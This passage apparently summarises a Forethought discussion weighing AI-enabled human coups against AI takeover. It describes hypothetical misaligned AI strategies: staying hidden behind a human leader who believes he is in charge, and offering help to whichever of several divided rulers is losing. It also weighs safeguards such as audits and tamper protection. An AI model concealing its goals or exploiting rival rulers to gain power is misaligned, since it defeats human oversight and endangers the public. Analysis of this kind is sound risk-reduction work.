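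This evidence is weaker if a misaligned system might wait before taking power openly. Suppose one in five AI systems capable of carrying out a coup is misaligned. If a misaligned system always took power at the first opportunity, a leader who found himself in charge would know that his AI was safe. If a misaligned system stayed hidden behind him half the time, there would still be a one in nine chance that his AI was misaligned. Such a system might keep him in place because foreign governments would rather deal with a human. Finnveden agreed that the argument then depends partly on definitions. If the AI is certain to win in the end, the rule of a leader who thinks he is in charge could count as either a human takeover or an AI takeover.

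Others in the discussion doubted that a coup would make the world much safer, because the international race could continue. A successful coup would also suggest that governments and companies had neglected precautions that help protect against misaligned AI, such as secure computer systems and independent audits.

Some people think a takeover by a few humans would be much less bad than a takeover by AI. If it were only a tenth as bad, a measure that made human takeover 5 percentage points less likely but AI takeover 1 point more likely would do more harm than good. Finnveden therefore advised checking how each measure affects both risks. For example, preventing the government from combining all advanced AI development in one project might make a coup less likely but increase the risk from misaligned AI by letting competition continue. The Forethought discussion argues that most of the proposed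 measures reduce both risks, including audits, protection against tampering, and clear rules for AI used by the government and the military.

A misaligned AI would have more opportunities if the rulers were divided, because it could offer its help to whichever one was losing. Each ruler would also have good reason to look for signs that his rival's AI was disloyal. But a ruler who found some might keep them secret and try to recruit the AI himself.
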